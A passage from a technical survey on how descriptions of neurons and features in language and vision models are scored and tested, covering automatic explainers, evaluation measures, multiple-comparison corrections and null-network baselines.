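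ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

The score is 1 if the model's output stays the same when the predictions replace the real activations, and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. This takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which they found was a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

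Scores for GPT-2 XL averaged 0.151, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activation. Fewer than 1% of the model's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger subject models. They were higher with a more capable explainer, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used the neuron's response to them to revise its description. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people.

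A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the simulator may have misunderstood it, or the neuron may do something that no short phrase can capture. To test whether the format of the explainer's prompt was keeping scores low, Lee and colleagues replaced the long columns of tokens and activations with plain text and a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it hardly changed, from 0.121 to 0.124, so the prompt format was probably not the main cause of GPT-4's low scores.

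Lee and colleagues also rated descriptions themselves, without knowing which prompt had produced them, for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original study. GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, while the simulation score for those neurons averaged 0.23. Part of the gap could come from their simulator, a version of GPT-3.5. But a person comparing a description with highlighted text can also see that it fits the highlights much more easily than they can see how often it would apply to text where the neuron is inactive.

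Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to agree better with the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search altered each direction until it matched its description, the result shows that describable directions exist in the layer, but not that the network uses them.

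### Every neuron in Llama 3.1

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. These neurons are gated, so their activations can be positive or negative, and each of these two poles gets its own description. The poles are often related. For example, one neuron is strongly negative in text about Seattle and the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases like "east coast".

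The top-activating examples came from a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text. For each pole, the explainer received 10 to 20 examples with the most active tokens marked, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator scored each candidate on 25 excerpts not shown to the explainer, 20 of them top-activating and five random, and the highest-scoring candidate went into the database.

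Writing many candidate descriptions matters because most of them can be bad. For one neuron in the last layer, the top-activating examples included Russian, Italian and legal English in capitals. Four of the five candidates shown in the report, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

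To keep this affordable, Choi and colleagues trained both models for the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, using the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. For the simulator, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real activations to predict a neuron's activations across a whole excerpt at once. The total cost was about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

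They then compared the descriptions with human ones for 100 random neurons. Four experts had tried the task, and the one whose descriptions scored best, a co-author of the report, described all 100 neurons. This expert tried about three descriptions per neuron and could revise them after seeing the simulator's scores. On fresh excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

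The fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, so it might favour that style. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that they prompted but did not train. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic description won for 65 neurons. The automatic method still led, but the scores depend heavily on the simulator. The method also had 25 attempts for each neuron, while the human had about three. The comparison does show that a person working for a few minutes on each neuron could not beat the automatic method on the method's own score.

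The scores of 0.151 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for Llama can't be compared directly to judge which model's neurons are more readable, because the text, the simulator and the number of attempts also differed. The share of top-activating excerpts in the sample also rose from half to four-fifths. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in description scores to pipeline choices like these.

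Most newer systems keep the basic design and change the explainer. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to describe polysemantic neurons, but still scores the descriptions by correlation on held-out text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes models to describe features inside language models, and finds that a model describes its own features better than other models do, including more capable ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies automatic description to SAE features and finds them much more interpretable than neurons. A later section discusses this comparison and the 2026 claims about readable neurons.

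A description of a neuron's inputs doesn't show what its activation is used for, a gap that OpenAI had acknowledged. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) fills this gap by adding a second description, of the continuations that a group of neurons promotes or suppresses. To test this description, a simulator uses it to predict the group's effect on each continuation, on a scale from −10 to 10.

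Other systems create new inputs instead of relying on existing ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe two of these, MAIA and SASC. MAIA gives a language model tools for generating and editing images, which the model uses to form, test and revise guesses about a unit in an image network. SASC, which works on text, uses a model to write passages that fit a description, then measures how much more the unit responds to them than to unrelated text. On artificial units whose correct descriptions the researchers knew, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions.

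### The same neuron on different text

In all these systems except those that generate inputs, the description depends on the text in the probing dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can matter. BERT is a language model from Google that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each position in that list a neuron, although it isn't an MLP neuron.

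The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Someone who saw the results from only one collection would probably have been confident about what the neuron meant.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

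| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. More worryingly, the top-activating examples for random directions had a common theme just as often as those for neurons, even though we wouldn't expect a random mixture of 768 numbers to be a meaningful variable of the network.

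Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and sentences on the same topic lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in the same direction are questions about songs in one dataset and dated events in another. A third possible cause is that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

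Some of the patterns held over a wider range of activations. As the activation of neuron 275 rose, the word "quick" became steadily less frequent in the Quora questions. Steady trends like this were common within a single dataset. In the novels, 27% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

Scoring a description on held-out excerpts doesn't solve this problem if those excerpts come from the same collection as the ones used to write it. Held-out scoring protects against a description that fits a few excerpts by luck, but a neuron that looks like a song detector on some Quora questions will look like one on others too. Choi and colleagues reduced the risk by mixing chats with web pages. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

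### Testing the best descriptions

High-scoring descriptions can also fail on ordinary text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

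To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases they fired on were matches. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

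Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean, and got 0.56. When they paired descriptions with random neurons, the F1 score was zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contain real information. But among these 300 neurons, the original score did not predict which descriptions were more accurate, as its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1.

This test may be somewhat harsh, because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 based its descriptions on only the strongest activations. A description could be right about the strong responses and miss the weak ones. That would help explain the 50%, but not the "Thursday" error, where the neuron did not fire at all.

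The original score missed such errors because it used only five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if at least one excerpt contains "2001". The top-activating excerpts were selected because they contain "2000", and if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

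Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect the model's behaviour. They used simple tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as continuing "The year after 2023 is". While the model processed this prompt, they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this effect, so they also changed groups. For numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of a growing share of them, starting from the top. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, but those described as responding to numbers had more.

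Choosing neurons a third way worked much better: Huang and colleagues picked those that were most active on the relevant words in the test prompts and least active on the other words. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but the result still shows that the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, and that a simple activation statistic found them when the descriptions did not. A later section covers causal tests in more detail.

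### Comparing two vectors

The problem with top-and-random scores is part of a more general one. Since nearly all scores compare a unit's activation vector with a concept vector, Oikarinen and colleagues could test the formulas for that comparison. Two of the simplest are:

recall = active inputs that fit the description / all active inputs

precision = active inputs that fit the description / all inputs that fit

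A third score is the IoU from Network Dissection, computed over whole inputs instead of pixels. Recall and precision here treat the description as a prediction of when the unit fires. In the previous section's butterfly example, Gale and colleagues instead treated the unit as a detector of Monarchs, so what they called recall, the share of Monarchs on which the unit fires, is precision in these formulas.

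The six animal pictures from the first section show how the measures differ. The unit fires on two dogs and a cat, and not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and the overly broad "animal", and precision is the same for "pet" and the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best description. This matters when people are asked whether a unit's top-activating examples fit a description, because that test measures only recall. Raters who see these three pictures but not the bear are correct to say that "animal" fits.

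Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure. In the missing labels test, they started from the correct concept vector and randomly erased about half of its positive labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they roughly doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give the altered vector a lower score. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

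They tried 18 measures on simulated units and on real ones from vision and language models. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall). The averages for real units include some large failures:

| Measure | Score dropped with missing labels | Score dropped with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
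| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Most of the failures happen because many units fire rarely. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the share of active inputs that the description correctly predicts to be active and the share of inactive inputs that it correctly predicts to be inactive. Suppose that a unit fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens and the description covers exactly those tokens, so balanced accuracy and F1 are both 1. If the description also covered 1,000 inactive tokens, half of the tokens it covers would be wrong, but it would still be right about 99.9%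 of the inactive tokens. Balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.9995, while F1 would fall to 0.67.

The difference in mean activation has the opposite problem, because it barely drops when a description loses half of its correct labels. It is the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the description minus its average on those that don't. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on the 1,000 tokens that fit the correct description and 0 on the other 999,000. That description scores 1. If we remove half of its labels, the 500 tokens still labeled have an average of 1, and the average of the rest rises only to 0.0005, so the score is 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues found that on units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test. SAE training encourages features to fire rarely, so this problem is worst for some of the units that researchers now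 study most.

MAIA and SASC use scores much like this difference in means, but they also generate the inputs, which makes a narrow description even harder to catch. If someone describes the pet unit as "dog" and has a model draw dogs, the unit will fire on all of them, and the test won't show that it would also fire on cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. They also tried the measures on units with a known correct description, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked how reliably each measure ranked correct pairings of unit and description above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87. Top-and-random correlation scored only 0.66. Cosine similarity has the weakness of being very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

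### A description that looks 95% accurate

Top-and-random correlation uses the same formula as ordinary correlation, so its failure must come from the choice of inputs. To see how large the effect can be, suppose again that a unit fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. Its description fits 900 of those, plus 9,000 tokens on which the unit doesn't fire.

An analyst tests the description on 25 tokens where the unit fires and 25 random tokens. The description should correctly classify 22 or 23 of the active tokens and usually all 25 random ones, since it is wrong on fewer than 1% of random tokens. It therefore looks about 95% accurate. But over the whole corpus it fits 9,900 tokens, and the unit fires on only 900 of them, so only 9% of its predictions that the unit fires are correct.

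The other measures, worked out from the expected numbers, are no better on the small sample:

| Measure | 25 active and 25 random tokens | All 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| IoU | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Correlation, F1 and IoU all pass the label tests, but here they indicate a problem only when the tokens are representative. Accuracy doesn't indicate one even on the full corpus. A description that fitted no tokens would score higher than this one, at 99.9%. The correlation of 0.89 is also above the 0.8 at which OpenAI considered a neuron well explained.

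Using the full corpus would fix the problem, but having a large model judge a million tokens for every unit takes a lot of compute. Adding more random tokens helps only slowly. A random sample of 25 has about an 80% chance of containing none of the 9,000 tokens that the description wrongly covers. Choosing tokens that fit the description requires far fewer judgments. The unit would fire on only two or three of 25 such tokens, which would make the error obvious. Huang and colleagues did much the same when they had GPT-3.5 write sentences to fit each description.

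EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses another alternative, detection scoring. A model predicts from the description which excerpts activate the unit. The excerpts cover all levels of activation and include text that does not activate the unit, so the score also tests the weak activations that top-activating examples leave out. However, if the non-activating excerpts are chosen at random, they will still rarely include text that a too-broad description wrongly covers.

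The sample can also let a scorer do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about such structural shortcuts in evaluation data. Random variation in the scoring model seems to be a smaller concern. When the researchers rescored one description on the same text, fewer than 10% of the token-level values matched exactly, but the two sets of values correlated at 0.995 or more. A later section covers the statistical bounds that *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives for scores of this kind.

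### More than a single phrase

Some units have no accurate short description. Suppose that a unit responds strongly to dogs and weakly to other pets. "Dog" misses the weaker responses, and "pet" ignores the difference in strength. One solution is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts:

predicted activation = 2 × P(dog) + 1 × P(pet)

A unit can be described by a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × P(dog) + 1 × P(cat), where P is the probability, according to a person or a model, that the input contains the concept. The predicted activation is then 3 for a clear picture of a dog and 1 for a clear picture of a cat, and the analyst can correlate these predictions with the true activations. A weighted sum can also describe a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to cats and cars, without grouping its inputs under one vague label. But a long list of concepts can fit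 almost any unit and may be no easier to understand than the activations, so the analyst has to limit the number of terms and test the sum on new inputs.

Descriptions in ordinary language are also often ambiguous about which inputs should activate a unit. Huang and colleagues found the words "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions for GPT-2 XL. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", does not specify whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. A person could explain what they meant, but these methods produce only the phrase. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, since a program that takes text and returns a predicted activation leaves nothing to interpretation. A weighted sum removes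 only some of the ambiguity, because its weights are exact but somebody still has to decide what counts as a pet.

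## How do we know a pattern is not chance or an artefact of the method?

A search through hundreds of thousands of units will always turn up some that match a concept by chance. Statisticians have standard remedies for this, but studies of units don't always apply them. A harder problem is that some patterns would show up again on new data but would also appear in a network that has learned nothing.

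### Hundreds of thousands of tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real relationship. Many researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which gives a single test a one in twenty risk of a false positive. But Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and an analyst who tests all of them against one concept, such as "mentions of chess", should expect about 22,900 significant results even if no neuron is related to chess.

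The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 458,752, or about one in nine million. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, no matter how the neurons depend on each other. If the analyst tested 1,000 concepts instead of one, the threshold would be 1,000 times lower.

On a large dataset, even a very weak correlation can pass this strict test. With 10,000 independent inputs, a correlation of 0.02 between activation and concept gives a p-value of about 0.05. A correlation of 0.053 is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold, yet it accounts for less than 0.3% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Because a neuron that passes may have almost nothing to do with chess, a p-value is of little use without the size of the effect.

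Bonferroni is too strict for an analyst who expects many real findings and can tolerate a few false ones. The usual alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the findings. In the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the analyst chooses an acceptable share q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst then finds the largest k for which

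p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the k results with the smallest p-values. Suppose that q is 0.05 and 10,000 of the Llama neurons pass. The cut-off is then 10,000 / 458,752 × 0.05, or about 0.0011. Chance alone would put at most about 500 neurons below that cut-off, which is 5% of the 10,000.

This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Neurons in one network often respond alike, so false positives tend to occur together, and their number can be far from its expected value. An analyst can allow for this by shuffling the concept labels many times and recalculating every neuron's score each time. Shuffling breaks any link between the neurons and the concept but keeps the correlations among the neurons.

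### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

The calculations above also assume that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. They share a topic, an author and a language, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A thousand tokens from one French newspaper article are much weaker evidence of a "French neuron" than one token from each of a thousand French articles.

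A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are n tokens in documents of m tokens each, that the label is the same throughout a document (as it usually is for language), and that the activations of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of ρ. Then:

effective number of tokens = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a ρ of 0.1, the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 991 independent ones. If an analyst treated all 100,000 as independent, a correlation of 0.02 between a neuron and a language would have a p-value of about three in ten billion, far below the Bonferroni threshold. With 991 independent tokens, the p-value is about 0.5, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

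The remedy is to treat the document as the unit of sampling. Any shuffling of labels should be between documents, and any split of the data should keep each document whole. The problem is smaller for labels that change from token to token, such as "contains a digit".

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose a unit and to measure how strong its effect is. Suppose none of the 458,752 neurons has any relationship to a concept, and the probing dataset has 100 inputs. The correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the strongest will be about 0.45. If the analyst picks that neuron and reports its correlation on the same 100 inputs, they will report a strong correlation that is entirely due to chance. On 100 new inputs, its expected correlation is zero.

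The inflation is smaller when the neuron has a real relationship to the concept, but it doesn't disappear. The top neuron in a long list usually scores high partly because of a real relationship and partly by chance, and only the part due to the real relationship will carry over to new data.

The analyst can solve this with held-out data, by choosing the unit on one part of the data and measuring it on another. Saki Norouzi and colleagues did this with their part-of-speech neurons, and Choi and colleagues did it with their automatic descriptions. But Huang and colleagues' most successful method selected neurons using the test prompts, so its figure of 80% of the causal effect is probably somewhat too high.

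Besides the unit, analysts choose a layer, a cut-off for "active", a way of averaging over positions and the wording of the concept. If they adjust any of these choices after seeing the result on held-out data, that data is no longer an independent test.

### A significance test for selectivity

A test designed for this kind of search appears in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* by Knauer and Rodner (2026). A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner looked for something similar in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. Their tables described patients in emergency departments, and their concepts were diagnostic codes. For each pair of neuron and concept, they did the following:

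1. Calculate the mutual information between the neuron's activations and the concept, and do the same for every other neuron.
2. Find the share of neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high. For the best neuron out of N, this is 1/N.
3. Take the negative logarithm of that share. This is the pair's surprisal, and it is high if few neurons do as well.
4. Divide the surprisal by the sum of the neuron's surprisals over all C concepts. The result is the neuron's selectivity s for the concept.

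This selectivity is a share of a total, so it is not the class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues use. The null hypothesis is that no neuron has a preference for any concept and no concept for any neuron. Knauer and Rodner also assume that the scores are independent across neurons and across concepts. In that case, with many neurons, the share in step 2 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the surprisals follow an exponential distribution, and the probability of a selectivity of at least s is

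p = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

With two concepts, the p-value is 1 − s, so every way of dividing the total between them is equally likely. With 100 concepts, the average selectivity is 0.01. A neuron with a selectivity of 0.1 has ten times the average, and its p-value is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. But among 100,000 pairs, about three would reach that selectivity by chance.

Knauer and Rodner therefore multiply the smaller of two p-values, one for surprisal and one for selectivity, by 2NC. TabPFN has 2,304 neurons (N), 192 in each of 12 layers, so with 20 concepts (C) the multiplier would be 92,160. If one of the 20 concepts accounted for half of a neuron's surprisal, the p-value would be about two in a million before correction and 0.18 after it. The surprisal p-value can never be significant, because it is at least 1/N and the correction raises it above 1. As Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, selectivity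 in effect decides the result.

They ran the search for four prediction tasks and reported the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity for each:

| Prediction task | Concept of the best pair | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
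| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four are significant, and both would remain significant after a further correction for the four tasks. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, since neurons in a layer share their inputs and some diagnoses tend to occur together. Knauer and Rodner list this as a limitation, along with the scarcity of data for some codes. Transport accidents also came up in three different tasks, which is suspicious and might reflect how that code is distributed in the data.

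The significant neurons are not close to being grandmother cells either, and Knauer and Rodner don't claim that they are. The malformations neuron's surprisal of 6.13 implies that it had only the fifth-highest mutual information with its own concept. It stands out because it ranks low on most other codes.

### How much data a description needs

Choosing a description for a unit is also a search, through concepts instead of neurons, for one that fits the unit. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng point out in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* that this reverses machine learning, which searches for a network that fits a human concept. The mathematical bounds on the gap between a trained model's score on its training data and its true score therefore also apply to descriptions.

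The simplest bound is for accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit is active and the concept present, or neither. If an analyst scores |C| concepts on n independent inputs, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within r of its true value, where

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, r is 0.023. The concept with the highest measured score is then at most 2r, or 0.046, worse than the best concept in the set. The number of concepts affects r much less than the number of inputs does. For a single concept r would be 0.014, so going from one concept to 1,000 less than doubles r. Halving r takes four times as many inputs.

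For other measures, only some of the inputs count. Suppose that a unit is active on 500 of 10,000 inputs and a rare concept is present on 10, nine of them among the 500. The bounds for this one concept are:

| Measure | Inputs that count | Error bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| Share of the unit's active inputs that show the concept | 500 | 0.061 |
| IoU | 501 | 0.061 |
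| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 10 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | about 10 | 0.43 |

AUROC is the probability that the unit is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. For a concept this rare, the bound on its error is almost uninformative. To bring the bound down to 0.05, the analyst would need about 740 inputs that show the concept, or 740,000 random inputs. These bounds are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller, but simulations by Yan and colleagues confirmed that the last two measures in the table need far more data than the others when a concept is rare.

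Accuracy needs the least data to estimate precisely, but that doesn't justify using it. It had already failed Oikarinen and colleagues' label tests, so even a precise estimate of it is uninformative.

The bounds also require independent inputs and a fixed, finite list of concepts. Inputs drawn from text are independent only if the analyst samples one token or excerpt per document. If a language model writes a new description for each unit, the bounds apply only if it writes a fixed set of candidates before seeing the data used to score them.

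Yan and colleagues measure stability separately, by bootstrapping. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original one, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all, and choose the unit's concept again. After 100 repetitions, they count how often each concept won. They compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses the image and caption model CLIP to match units with concepts, on three image models:

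| Image model | Network Dissection: most frequent concept won | CLIP-Dissect: most frequent concept won |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection needed an average of seven concepts per unit to cover 90% of the repetitions. Reporting only the top concept would hide how arbitrary the choice was. Yan and colleagues propose reporting the whole set, and they derive a lower bound on the probability that it contains the right concept, provided that this concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a known margin. The repetitions add little running time because they reuse the recorded activations. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 repetitions added only about 30%.

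A description that is stable across resamples can still be wrong, because every resample comes from the same collection. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied BERT's neuron 221 using bootstrap resamples of the Quora questions alone, they would probably have described it as "the meaning of songs" nearly every time.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tests each of them. Using methods common at the time, they found that some of the salmon's voxels responded significantly to the photographs. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons, and their result helped start a wider reassessment of statistics in neuroscience. Other studies found that standard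 software produced too many false positives, that circular analyses had produced implausibly large correlations between brain and behaviour, and that different teams reached different conclusions from the same data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It tested a BERT model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about language. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. It then took each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated them with whether the review was positive or negative. Several of these correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations) also did better than guessing at predicting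 the sentiment of sentences it was not trained on.

A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. The paper separates four things that can go wrong with an explanation:

- Estimation error. The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analyst has not corrected for multiple tests. Paulo and Belrose (2026) give an example in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred when they changed the random seed.
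- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an analyst has to describe a polysemantic neuron with one phrase.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deepest of the four, and a later section covers the studies of it.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim. For example, a researcher treats a decodable concept as one that the network computes.

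The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch, because sentiment can be decoded to some extent from the activations of a network that doesn't compute it.

### Beating chance and beating a null network

A random network can pass the usual tests because it still transmits information about its input. A neuron with random weights gives one value for "excellent" and another for "dreadful". "Excellent" is more common in positive reviews and "dreadful" in negative ones, so the neuron's average activation will differ slightly between them. This difference is not due to chance and will appear again on held-out reviews.

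Comparing a result with chance, for example by shuffling the labels, tests only whether the activations contain any information about the concept. Almost any function of the input contains some, and with enough data the test will detect it. A correlation of 0.05 is 5 standard errors from zero with 10,000 independent inputs, and 50 standard errors from zero with a million. Comparing a trained network with null networks, which have the same architecture but lack the learned mechanism, tests whether the trained network does better. More data helps a unit pass this second test only if training made a difference.

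*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. The analyst picks a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. Then the analyst repeats the whole analysis on B null networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of null networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 null networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With B null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to reach 0.05 on a single test.

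The number of null networks limits how small a p-value can be, which is a problem when searching through many single units. A Bonferroni correction for 458,752 neurons would require more than nine million null networks. A practical solution is to record only the highest score of any neuron in each null network. With 20 null networks, a neuron in the trained network that beats all 20 of these maxima has a p-value of 1/21. This p-value already accounts for the search, because every null network was searched in the same way.

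As a null, the analyst can use fully random weights, randomise only one block of layers, take a checkpoint from early in training, or rotate a layer's activations. These nulls test different things. For example, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet and showed that concepts match individual units better than random mixtures of units. A comparison with a fully random network couldn't have shown this. A rotation also requires no training and at most one more pass through the network.

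Probing results can look much weaker when the baseline is a randomised network instead of guessing. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the layers of a trained BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomised copies of the network. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the randomised copies did grow in the later layers. But a researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing would have reported a strong result for every layer.

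In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those trained on BERT's middle layers did better than probes trained on the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no grammar. A word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, since "the" is nearly always an article, and random layers preserve that information. The effect of training is the trained network's advantage over the random copies, which was much smaller than its advantage over guessing.

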